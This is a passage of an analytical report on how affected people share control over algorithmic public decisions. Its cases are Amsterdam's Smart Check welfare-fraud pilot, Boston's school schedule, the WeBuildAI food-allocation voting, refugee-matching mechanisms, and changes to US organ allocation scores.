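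The city chose to equalise the false positive share because a wrongful investigation harms the person investigated, and it thought groups should bear this burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the tool's efficiency. The city was reasoning from the applicants' side, but the measure it chose protects groups more than individuals. If the tool had wrongly selected 150 people per 1,000 in each group, an honest Dutch applicant would have had a 28% chance of selection and an honest non-Dutch applicant 37%. Some claimants would probably have preferred to equalise those chances. The Participation Council's recorded objections did not cover the choice of measure, although that choice mattered at least as much as the list of variables.

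No fairness measure establishes whether a tool is discriminatory under the law. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* reports that the computer scientist Hilde Weerts, writing for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, found that such methods cannot adequately demonstrate or prevent discrimination.

### Reweighting and the pilot

Before putting the tool into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it selected, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's chosen measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were also more likely to be wrongly selected than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged women and Dutch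 nationals more often.

The team then reweighted the training data so that the model would learn a weaker link between foreign nationality and error. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of people with Western nationalities and less to those of people with non-Western nationalities. It did the opposite among cases with nothing wrong. This nearly closed the gap between the nationalities. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants. The city had not checked how the tool treated parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could look fair to migrants in general and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

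Sources differ on the pilot's dates. Guo and colleagues say that officials set March 2023 as the start. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives April to July, the city's own account gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The register's dates seem to be planned ones, since the entry describes the evaluation as still to come. The tool was screening real applicants in June and July, and it processed nearly 1,600 applications in all.

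The bias reversed during the pilot. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly selected, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly selected. Some of this may be due to chance, because only a fraction of the 1,600 applicants can have been wrongly selected. The city described its bias analysis as inconclusive in its evaluation.

The city and the journalists also disagree about how well the tool worked. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the evaluation found that the tool appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better at finding cases that deserved one. These findings conflict if they compare the same things. For example, if caseworkers wrongly selected 55 of 100 applications, a tool that selected 130 at the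 same error rate would wrongly select about 72.

Lighthouse's version is more convincing. Lighthouse published its code and the figures behind it, while the city gave a conclusion without numbers. A threshold that was too low would also explain the extra investigations. Still, the exact figures are uncertain, because the city ran Lighthouse's tests on its own computers and could not fully reproduce the earlier results. It is also unclear what either side could compare the tool with. Guo and colleagues say that a person reviewed each application alongside the tool, but Lighthouse says that the tool had replaced the caseworkers' screening. According to the register, staff checked the applications that the tool selected. Those checks would expose the tool's false positives but would not show whom caseworkers would have chosen.

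Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold could easily have reduced the number of investigations. It found the reversed bias harder to explain, and this ended the project.

### Who stopped Smart Check

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the executive and the elected city council to end the project. De Koning and others on the team wanted to keep testing, perhaps for another year. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced he was stopping the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. He later said other parties would rightly have criticised him if he had continued with a biased tool. Two parties asked for a technical briefing, and on 17 April 2024 the city council agreed with his decision. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, but both decisions came earlier.

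By April the Participation Council no longer existed. The executive proposed abolishing it on 12 December 2023, within weeks of stopping the pilot, and the city council agreed on 24 January. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) gives the reason that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly. The timing is only weak evidence of retaliation, since the alderman had just done what the Participation Council wanted.

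Amsterdam went without a formal claimants' council for a year. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the new council, like the old one, can only advise, and the executive appoints its members and chair. Former members of the Participation Council may not join, so that others get a turn. The rule is reasonable in general, but here it excludes the claimants who know most about Smart Check. In October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) opened the council to experts and others with relevant experience, while aiming to keep at least six of up to twelve seats for claimants and their organisations.

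There is little sign that the Participation Council's advice caused the city to stop using the tool, although the city notes in its account that the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. The city had the advice for about 20 months before it stopped, and in that time it built, corrected and launched the tool. It decided to stop after the pilot's results and de Zwart's recommendation, and the alderman gave bias as the reason. If the pilot had shown no bias, the Participation Council's complaints about privacy and proportionality would have been as strong as before, but the city would very probably have kept the tool. The Participation Council predicted the problem well, and its advice may have made officials look harder for bias, though recent Dutch welfare scandals had already given them reason to.

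The Participation Council could influence the tool's settings, for example by getting a variable removed, but only the alderman and the city council could end the project. Elected politicians heard about it late. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, told Guo and colleagues that members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and that the executive was informing them rather than asking for their approval. They did not know enough to try to stop the tool, although the claimants' representatives, who had no power to stop it, had known about it since 2021.

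### Boston's school start times

Boston's school district surveyed families about their preferences before a computer program chose new school start times, and it still faced a revolt. The city's public schools start at different times so that one bus can serve several of them. In 2017 the district had researchers at MIT use an optimisation program to find a better schedule. *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the method. The district wanted later starts for teenagers, who need the sleep, earlier finishes for young children and lower bus costs, and it also drew on the survey.

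The schedule the district published that December would have cut the share of high-school pupils starting before 8 a.m. from about three-quarters to 6%. It would also have changed the hours of more than four-fifths of schools and moved some primary schools to a 7:15 start, so their pupils would have finished in the early afternoon, while many parents were at work. Thousands of people signed petitions, parents protested at public meetings, and the superintendent withdrew the plan about two weeks after announcing it.

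Officials can use a survey to find out which school start times families like. They will find it much harder to ask what a family would lose by giving up the hours around which it has arranged jobs and childcare, especially before anyone knows which families will have to. Ofqual's consultation on exam grades had the same weakness. Families who answered the Boston survey gave the program information about their preferences, but answering did not mean that they agreed to the result.

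Boston's families had no formal right to advise on the schedule, yet they defeated it in two weeks. There were many of them, and the mayor, who appoints the school committee, needed their votes. Amsterdam's welfare recipients numbered about 35,000 at the end of 2024, fewer than one in twenty residents. An alderman could disappoint them without losing many votes until the pilot produced results that other parties could attack.

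When they withdrew their tools, both cities also returned to older arrangements that had their own faults. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito of MIT argued in the *Boston Globe* that the program had done what officials asked, and that Boston's old schedule had favoured white pupils. In Amsterdam, screening went back to caseworkers, whose errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept. Responding to the same point, Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates would rather have talked about benefits that lagged behind prices and the paperwork claimants have to complete, but the city had asked them about its algorithm.

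### What advisory power is worth

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* is the classic criticism of consultation that a government may ignore. Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation in urban programmes, ranked eight forms of participation by how much power each gives citizens over the outcome.

| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's description | What citizens can do |
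| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation, therapy | Non-participation | Listen while officials try to educate or cure them |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism | Receive information, give opinions and, at the top, advise |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power | Negotiate with officials, or take decisions themselves |

The Participation Council fits placation, in which citizens may advise but officials keep the right to decide. The ladder explains why van der Vliet and her colleagues could be heard at length and still lose. It is less useful for measuring what they gained. Removing age from the model was a real change, but the council would have been on the same rung if the city had ignored it completely. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification.

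Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano apply a similar suspicion to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's time and knowledge, then cites their involvement as proof that its system is acceptable. They want organisations to recognise participation as work and to build long-term relationships with participants, instead of consulting them briefly on a project whose purpose is already fixed.

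Some of this applies to Amsterdam. The project was about two years old when officials first presented it to the Participation Council, yet the city's account says that citizen participation played a crucial role in its development. On the other hand, officials explained the tool in detail and acted on some of the criticism, and the city later disclosed that the council had rejected it. This suggests that the city wanted more than a show of support. The more serious fault is that the register entry, which was supposed to inform residents, listed the tool's advantages and three impact assessments in 2023 but did not mention that the claimants' own council had advised the city to stop.

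There are also good reasons to keep such a council advisory. The executive appointed the members of the Participation Council, and the city's claimants had no vote on them. A veto would have let 15 appointed people overrule a city council that answers to everyone, including taxpayers and the applicants whom a better tool might have spared an investigation. An explanatory note by Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) describes participation as a shift of control, to varying degrees, and therefore as fundamentally a political judgement. A veto would also have favoured existing practice. If the city had obeyed the Participation Council in March 2022, it might never have compared the tool's errors with its caseworkers' and discovered whom the caseworkers were treating unfairly. Officials also have a reason to appoint agreeable members if a council can block them.

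These arguments support the government's right to reject advice, but not a right to do so quietly. Amsterdam has considered stricter terms for its elected district committees. Under a rule text in Officiële bekendmakingen (2025), the Dutch official gazette, a district's executive must adopt advice that a majority of the committee supports and that fits the city's policies and budget. The executive may depart from that advice only in writing and for very weighty reasons. An appointed council has a weaker claim to that much power, but it could reasonably ask for a written answer, with a copy to the city council. Without one, claimants who lose the argument can campaign or go to court, as the National Client Participation Council did with other groups over the fraud-detection system SyRI, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025). In Amsterdam, a written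 answer in spring 2022 would have shown elected politicians that the claimants' council opposed Smart Check, a year before the pilot began.

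## Formulas that share control between the government and affected people

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city, but the city decided afterwards how much weight to give the advice. Some researchers have tried to settle this in advance by writing each side's share of control into the software. One design, WeBuildAI, gives several groups a weighted vote on every decision the tool makes. Another, the constrained priority mechanism, lets a government set a minimum result and lets refugee families choose where to live as long as that minimum can still be met.

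### Models that vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and caterers and finds volunteers to drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its staff used to choose the recipient of each donation by hand, each handling more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations. A rule that favoured poor districts would have sent food where people needed it most, but many donors are in richer districts, so volunteers might have had to drive further. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the people involved to make this trade-off themselves.

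The project had 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three staff members who oversee the matching, eight representatives of recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Apart from the staff, they had all answered an email from the charity, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues thought those people knew too little about the delivery service to judge its effects on everyone else, so the recipient organisations spoke for them. This is much like a welfare office consulting advice charities instead of claimants.

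Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. The recipients differed in up to eight factors, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. From these choices the software estimated a weight β for each factor, which gives any recipient the score

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈,

where each x is the recipient's value on one factor. The model treats a person's judgement on the day as this score plus a random error, so the further apart two scores are, the more reliably the person picks the higher one. The analytic hierarchy process asks people how important each factor is, whereas this method works it out from their decisions about cases.

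Participants could also write their own points system. Of the 15 who compared their rules with the model learned from their answers, ten kept the learned model and five kept their rules. The two methods sometimes brought out different values in the same person. One staff member put travel time first when she compared cases, but favoured poverty and income when she wrote rules. She kept the learned model because it was closer to how she had to work. Accuracy alone cannot determine which model should represent someone. A man from a recipient organisation kept his rules even though they predicted 76% of his answers to new comparisons and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

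When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. If there are m organisations, a model gives m − 1 points to the one it ranks first, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero. The software multiplies the points by the voting weight of the participant's group and adds them up for each organisation. A staff member then sees the top twelve organisations, with each group's average ranking of them, and makes the final choice.

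### What a share of the vote is worth

The researchers asked participants how much each group's vote should count and averaged the answers.

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 participants who gave weights put the staff highest, because the staff run the service and know all of it. These weights therefore favor knowledge and responsibility. Weights in proportion to stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, would presumably have given much more to whoever speaks for hungry people. Averaging also gave each participant an equal say about the weights, so the weights for the later vote were themselves set by an unweighted vote. The average might have been different if more donors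 had taken part. Somebody has to choose the rule for that earlier vote without relying on the formula.

A group's share of the vote can overstate its power, as on the oversight board imagined earlier. Suppose only two organisations are eligible for a donation and each group votes as a block. The staff, with 46%, win if any other group joins them, since even the donors' 11% brings the total to 57%. The other three groups can beat the staff only by all voting together, which gives them 54%. The recipient organisations, with 24%, therefore have exactly as much power as the donors. The real tool ranks hundreds of organisations, and members of a group often disagree, so influence probably follows the official shares more closely.

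The Borda rule also gives people a reason to misreport their views. Suppose three pantries are open: one nearby in a rich district, one far away in a poor district, and one in between. The staff prefer them in order of distance, nearest first, and everyone else prefers the reverse order.

| Pantry | Points if the staff vote honestly | Points if the staff rank the middle pantry first |
| --- | --- | --- |
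| Near | 46 × 2 + 54 × 0 = 92 | 46 × 1 + 54 × 0 = 46 |
| Middle | 46 × 1 + 54 × 1 = 100 | 46 × 2 + 54 × 1 = 146 |
| Far | 46 × 0 + 54 × 2 = 108 | 46 × 0 + 54 × 2 = 108 |

The staff avoid the pantry they like least by pretending to prefer the middle one. Lee and colleagues consider this kind of manipulation very unlikely in their system, because a participant's model votes on many future donations that nobody can foresee. That is plausible for food deliveries but less reassuring for a fraud tool, where claimants would usually gain by exaggerating in the same direction every time.

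### What changed at the food charity

Lee and colleagues ran the finished tool on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 20% of the donations, compared with 5% when staff allocated them. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone receives the same and 100 when one organisation receives everything, fell from 68 to 42. The median poverty rate in the districts that received food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip shortened slightly, from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

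The more even distribution is weak evidence of the participants' values, since choosing recipients at random would have produced a Gini index of 32. The shift towards poorer districts without longer trips is better evidence that the tool did what participants wanted. However, these results come from a simulation. The researchers excluded organisations that were closed or did not take that type of food, but the staff's record also reflects other problems that arise on a real day, such as a pantry with a full fridge.

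Everyone interviewed at the end said that involving several groups made the tool seem fairer and made them trust the charity more. Eight had more sympathy for the staff, some because they had found the decisions hard themselves. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still called the tool fair because everyone had built it. The interviewees had volunteered for a long project and were talking to the researchers who ran it, so their answers cannot show whether a pantry that took no part and now received fewer donations would find the tool fair.

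The models were useful even apart from the voting. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips, but learned that some gave equal weight to the recipients' needs. Staff also learned that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour large organisations. A government office could collect such models to test its assumptions about claimants while keeping the decision for itself. Lee and colleagues describe this as a weaker form of participation.

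### A minimum for the government, a choice for each family

Deciding where to settle refugees is a different kind of problem because the decision can differ for each family. In *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2019) propose dividing control between the family and the government. The government wants refugees to find work, so it uses a model to predict each family's chance of employment in each place. It then sets a minimum for the average chance across all families in their assigned places. Each family ranks the places it has a view about and leaves the rest tied at the bottom.

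The software puts the families in random order and starts with the first family's favourite place. It checks that the place has room, and that the minimum would still be attainable if the family went there:

The formula adds the scores of the families already placed, this family's score in this place, and the highest total the remaining families could reach. It then divides the sum by the number of families, and the result must be at least the minimum.

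If the place passes both checks, the family gets it. If not, the software tries the family's next choice. A family that gets none of the places it ranked waits until the end, when the software places all the waiting families to maximize their overall predicted employment.

Acharya and colleagues prove that this procedure is constrained efficient and strategy-proof. Constrained efficient means that no other assignment meeting the minimum would give one family a place it likes better without giving another family a place it likes less. Strategy-proof means that no family can do better by lying about its preferences. A family's own ranking doesn't affect its position in the queue or which places are open to it when its turn comes, so it can only lose by hiding its favourite.

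The second guarantee may not hold if a family cares about the places it left tied at the bottom, because it may sometimes get a better result by lying. A form with room for only ten of forty places could cause this problem, because a family might drop a popular favourite to make room for a safer choice.

An example from the paper shows what efficiency leaves undecided. Two families must each be placed in one of three locations, A, B and C, and each location has room for one family. The numbers in brackets are the families' predicted chances of employment.

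| | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 3rd choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family 1 | A (0.1) | B (0.5) | C (0.9) |
| Family 2 | A (0.1) | C (0.5) | B (0.9) |

The government requires an average of at least 0.45. If Family 1 goes first, it gets A, because Family 2 could still go to B and bring the average to 0.5. Family 2 would then prefer C, but that would lower the average to 0.3, so it has to take B, its last choice. If Family 2 goes first, it gets A and Family 1 gets its own last choice, C. A compromise would place Family 1 in B and Family 2 in C, giving each its second choice and again an average of 0.5. This compromise is also constrained efficient, but the procedure cannot produce it in either order, because whichever family goes first takes A, and the government's minimum then forces the other into its last choice.

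Changing the minimum in the same example changes how much the families' preferences count.

| Government's minimum | First family in the queue gets | Second family gets | Average chance of employment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.3 | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 0.3 |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.5 | 1st choice | 3rd choice | 0.5 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.9 | 3rd choice | 3rd choice | 0.9 |

The order of the queue also matters, since reshuffling it in simulations with 100 families changed the share who got one of their top three places by between 5 and 18 percentage points. Acharya and colleagues suggest starting with families whose job prospects are similar everywhere, because where they live barely affects the government's employment results. This would satisfy more families, but the researchers warn that it could systematically push people of certain backgrounds towards the back.

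### The 561 families

Acharya and colleagues tested the mechanism on the records of 561 refugee families who arrived in the United States in the third quarter of 2016. A resettlement agency had placed them in about 40 locations. The study defines employment as having a job 90 days after arrival.

| Assignment | Employment | Families in one of their top three places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency's actual placements | 34% (observed) | Not reported |
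| Mainly by preference | 41% (predicted) | 25% |
| The highest minimum the government could set | 52% (predicted) | 15% |

A government that set the minimum employment rate at the existing 34% would not restrict the families at all, because following their preferences already led to a predicted rate of 41%. Between 41% and 52%, every increase in the minimum takes preferred places away from some families, and the last few points cause the largest losses. A minimum halfway between 41% and 52% would therefore cause less than half of the loss that families would bear at 52%.

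The places that families were thought to prefer had almost no connection with the places where they were likely to find work, so the last step probably explains much of the rise in employment from 34% to 41%. That step places families who are still waiting by predicted employment, and many would have been waiting because families mostly wanted the same few places.

The report says "thought to prefer" because nobody had asked the refugees. The researchers trained a model on earlier refugees to predict how likely each family was to move away from each location within 90 days, then assumed that the family's favourite was the place it was least likely to leave. Moving is expensive, so a move probably reflects what a family wants, but a family that stays may be unable to afford to leave. When the researchers tried to correct for the cost of moving, fewer families got a top-three place at every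 level of the minimum. The 25% and 15% therefore measure how well the mechanism would satisfy guesses about refugees' wishes. *Priority Blockers* (2026), a study of matching methods that uses records of 329 refugee families, also has to simulate their preferences.

The employment figures are also predictions. Software that sends each person wherever their predicted chance of employment is highest tends to choose places where the prediction happens to be too high. If the same model then evaluates the result, these errors look like employment gains. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, built an artificial set of refugees for whom no assignment could beat a random one. The usual evaluation method still estimated that matching raised employment by about 60%.

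In reply, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, used only the cases of refugees whom American officials had happened to send where the software would have sent them. They estimated that matching purely for employment would raise employment by 14 percentage points, close to the 13 that the original method predicted. The 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 29 points, so the true gain could be much smaller. If the predictions were inflated, a government that relied on them would be taking away families' preferred places in return for jobs that never appeared.

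### What governments have used

No government appears to have used either formula as its designers intended. WeBuildAI was made for a charity, and its builders still planned to deploy it when they published their results. Governments have been more interested in the employment half of the refugee design. Switzerland's migration authority tested software that recommends a canton for each refugee case, and Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, report results for 2,000 cases placed between 2020 and 2023. After three years, at least one adult was working in 47.7% of the cases placed the usual way, and the software raised this by 5.2 percentage points. Among individuals, employment rose by 4.6 points, less than half the 11 points researchers predicted in 2018 from old Swiss data. The trial had to follow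 nationality quotas that were not part of the prediction, and it began just before the pandemic.

Swiss officials chose the information the model could use and its target, the share of months a refugee spent in work over three years. Refugees had no say in where they went, except in narrow cases such as close family ties or health needs. They did not know whether the software had chosen their canton, and the law restricted moves to another one. The old system ignored their wishes too, so they had no less say under the software. Bansak and colleagues argue that refugees who knew nothing about their own circumstances would have reason to prefer the job prospects the software offers. That is a fair argument about jobs, but a refugee might still accept a lower chance of work to live near friends.

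Germany has come closer to sharing control. According to a summary by Match'In (2026), a project of two universities and several federal states, its software ranks municipalities for each asylum seeker by combining the person's needs and preferences, including hobbies or a wish to live near nature, with information from municipalities about housing, jobs and services. Match'In's *Pilot project for the distribution of asylum seekers* reports tests in more than 20 municipalities with adults travelling alone. A second phase, which runs until 2027, extends the method to families and is developing an app for asylum seekers to enter their own details. An earlier pilot, described in Re:Match's *ReMatch Report Findings and recommendations* (2024), also counted preferences when 78 people who had fled Ukraine were moved from Poland to six German municipalities.

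Match'In asks people what they want, which the American researchers could not do. But its ranking is only a proposal to the authority that makes the placement. Asylum seekers have no guarantee like the one in the constrained priority mechanism, which gives a family its favourite place unless that place is full or the minimum could no longer be met.

### Who sets the numbers, and who can refuse

A government minimum could also divide control over other tools. Suppose the legislature requires the welfare office to catch at least 60 frauds in every 1,000 applications and lets claimants choose any threshold that does so. Claimants would prefer 0.8, but it catches only 27. They would settle for 0.5, which catches 69 and is still well above the government's preferred 0.2. If the legislature required 100 frauds, 0.2 would be the only one of these three thresholds to qualify. Claimants would then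 have nothing left to decide, although the office could still say it shared control with them. Claimants would also need a way to agree among themselves, because a threshold applies to everyone, whereas each refugee family can choose for itself.

The minimum is therefore the most important number in the design, and Acharya and colleagues leave it to the government. They suggest that officials could fix it in advance or compare the projected results for a range of minimums and pick the assignment they like best. The second option gives officials more power, since they would see how much following the families' wishes would lower the projected results before deciding how far to respect them. It also weakens the protection against lying, because the proof assumes a fixed minimum, and the families' rankings could influence which minimum officials choose. A legislature that set the number before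 anyone submitted a ranking would avoid both problems. It could also set WeBuildAI's group weights in public, so that voters could at least hold it responsible for them.

Neither design lets people reject the tool itself. WeBuildAI's participants had to choose one of two recipients in every comparison. Acharya and colleagues assume that every family would rather be placed somewhere than nowhere, so a refugee who objects to being placed by software can only rank the places or leave them tied. If Amsterdam's Participation Council had held 24% of the votes inside Smart Check, it could have changed which applicants the tool selected, but not whether the city used it. Members who refused to compare cases would have had no models to vote on their behalf, and the other groups would have decided without them. The city could have held a separate vote on whether to build the tool, but it would first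 have had to decide how much the claimants' votes should count.

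## Organ allocation: a score built with patients and later changed over their objections

American patients have helped write the rules for allocating donated organs for more than twenty years, although no formula like WeBuildAI's guarantees them a share of the decision. They have relied on hearings, committee seats and surveys, which officials have usually taken seriously. Patients helped change a kidney score this way between 2004 and 2014, but these channels did not prevent the national transplant network from changing its lung score in November 2025, against the advice of its own lung specialists and before the public could comment.

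### Who sets the rules

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 required the federal health department to contract for a national network to match donated organs with patients. That network, OPTN, also ran the 2022 kidney exercise. Its members include transplant hospitals and the regional organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency of the health department, oversees OPTN.

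A federal regulation known as the Final Rule requires an organ allocation policy to follow sound medical judgement, avoid wasting organs, promote patients' access to transplants and place organs efficiently. A policy may consider where a patient lives only as far as these aims require. The rule gives the aims no weights, so somebody has to decide how far away a sicker patient must be before the organ goes to someone closer.

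OPTN's board makes that decision. A committee for each organ, mostly transplant professionals with a few patients and relatives, drafts policies and recommends them to the board. The Final Rule does not require the board to follow a committee's advice, but it does require the board to let OPTN members and the public comment on proposed policies and to consider their comments. It also reserves at least a quarter of the board's seats for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families.

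HRSA separated the board from that of the contractor that had run the network since the 1980s, and newly elected directors took office in July 2025. During this reorganisation, eight directors who represented patients and donors resigned. AST, the largest professional transplant society in North America, stated that their departure left the board in breach of the Final Rule, the federal regulation that sets a quota for such representatives.

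### How the kidney score changed

*Voices in the Code* (2022), by technology policy scholar David Robinson, describes how the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) rewrote its kidney rules. When the work began in 2004, waiting time largely decided who got a kidney. Patients could understand this rule, but it wasted some of the years that kidneys could have worked. A kidney that might have lasted thirty years could go to someone likely to live for five, while a young patient could get a poor one, outlive it and rejoin the queue.

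The kidney committee's first idea was to rank candidates by life years from transplant (LYFT), the number of years a patient could expect to live with a new kidney minus the number they could expect without one. A year on dialysis counted for less than a year with a working kidney. Ignoring that adjustment, a 30-year-old woman who would live 35 more years with a transplant and 20 without one would gain 15 years, while a 65-year-old man who would live 11 more years with a transplant and 6 without one would gain 5. She would rank ahead of him even if he had been on dialysis for six years and she had started last month.

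OPTN presented LYFT at a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007. Patients and doctors objected that it would shift kidneys from older patients to younger ones. Critics at the meeting and in the following years also thought that predictions of one person's survival were too uncertain to carry so much weight, and that few patients could follow the calculation. The committee gave up LYFT and looked for a more acceptable plan. A 2011 plan would have offered most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but the committee abandoned it too after the health department warned that it would conflict with the law against age discrimination.

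The version the board adopted in 2013 and introduced in December 2014 keeps a little of the original aim. The fifth of kidneys likely to last longest go first, with some exceptions, to the fifth of adult candidates likely to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time still largely determines who gets the rest. Waiting time now counts from the day a patient starts dialysis, even if a hospital puts them on the list years later. This change helped Black patients, who had often joined the list late. Simulations predicted that each year's transplants would give patients about 8,400 more years of life than under the old rules. Ranking everyone by LYFT would have gained more than this compromise, and much of the difference would have gone to younger patients.

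Robinson partly credits the simulations for the quality of the debate. They showed roughly how many kidneys each age group and race would get under each proposal, so people could argue about outcomes without understanding the statistics. But Robinson is cautious about the public's role. Few patients spoke at meetings, and those who did had the time, health and confidence to attend. Patients whom no doctor had referred for a transplant were missing, and the argument about how to rank people on the list drew attention away from how people got onto it. The process also took ten years, during which kidneys were allocated under rules that few people defended.

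It is hard to say how much patients influenced the result, since doctors and government lawyers were pressing similar objections. But the committee heard the objections before the proposal was final, and the committee itself withdrew it.

### The lung score and its weights

Until March 2023, OPTN ranked most lung candidates by urgency and expected benefit within zones around the donor's hospital. The first zone ended at 250 nautical miles, so a patient at 240 could come before a much sicker one at 260. OPTN then replaced the zones with a single score in which distance counts on a gradual scale, an approach it calls continuous distribution. The table lists the score's parts and their weights before and after the change the board approved in 2025.

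| Part of the score | Weight before | Weight after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency: expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Difficulty of finding a match: blood type, antibodies and height | 15% | 14.2% |
| Priority for patients under 18 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Priority for people who once donated an organ | 5% | 4.7% |
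| Placement efficiency: distance between the two hospitals | 10% | 15% |

Patients helped choose the first weights. In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the New York Cardiothoracic Transplant Consortium describes a two-year process involving nearly 200 clinicians, patients and administrators. Participants compared the factors with one another, and MIT researchers helped the Lung Committee model the effects of different weights. According to the consortium, the committee gave placement efficiency a 10% weight because simulations predicted fewer deaths among the sickest candidates when distance counted for little. The simulations therefore influenced the figure at least as much as the participants' preferences did.

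A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds that the new score appears to have improved access for short candidates, women and some patients whose antibodies make them hard to match. Patients with blood type O, and those with the most antibodies, still did worse than others. Lungs also travelled further, and procurement organisations departed from the list order more often.

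### Why HRSA wanted a change

For each donated lung, OPTN's software ranks the candidates by score, and the procurement organisation is supposed to offer the lung to them in that order. If the organisation skips someone, OPTN calls this allocation out of sequence (AOOS). An organisation may do this because it fears the lung will go to waste before anyone accepts it. In 2024, about 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence.

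HRSA had a serious argument against this practice. A weight that patients helped to choose does nothing for a patient whom the procurement organisation skips, and nobody has consulted patients about the reasons for skipping. HRSA's representatives told the Lung Committee that the problem had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list. They also noted that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 score had changed allocation most, but not in the West, where it had changed little. That pattern is better evidence that the score partly caused the problem than a national rise in skipping alone would be. But it doesn't show why organisations skipped patients, and committee members complained that HRSA had no data on the reasons.

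By then HRSA had also paused OPTN's work on similar scores for other organs. Raymond Lynch, the head of HRSA's transplant branch, explained why in a memo to the board that September, *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* (Lynch, 2025). The main reason he gave was practical, that OPTN was short of money and had to put donor safety and out-of-sequence allocation first. If OPTN wanted to resume the work, HRSA asked it to submit a plan for reducing out-of-sequence allocation of lungs and another for monitoring the next organ to get such a score.

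The pause delayed the points score that was meant to draw on the answers of kidney patients and professionals who had compared factors in 2022. OPTN did not reject their answers, but the participants had no way to make anyone finish the score.

### Two votes in November

On 14 October 2025, the Lung Committee was still preparing a plan to help candidates with blood type O get transplants sooner (OPTN 2025). Two days later, the board told the committee to assess changes that might reduce out-of-sequence allocation. By 30 October, members were looking at the first simulations of a higher weight for placement efficiency (OPTN 2025).

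The committee was open to some experiments. Its options on 13 November included a short trial of extra points for efficiency, more modelling, and simpler procedures that the board had approved but OPTN had not yet introduced (OPTN, 2025).

The committee voted four days later. The minutes (OPTN, 2025) show that 12 members recommended leaving the weight alone while OPTN monitored the trend, and record no votes for any other option. The vice chair then asked which change members would choose if the board insisted on one. Nine chose a weight of 15%, with a new scale that gives hospitals beyond 400 nautical miles far fewer points, and three abstained. The patient groups that later described the committee's opposition as unanimous were right about the first vote but usually left out the second.

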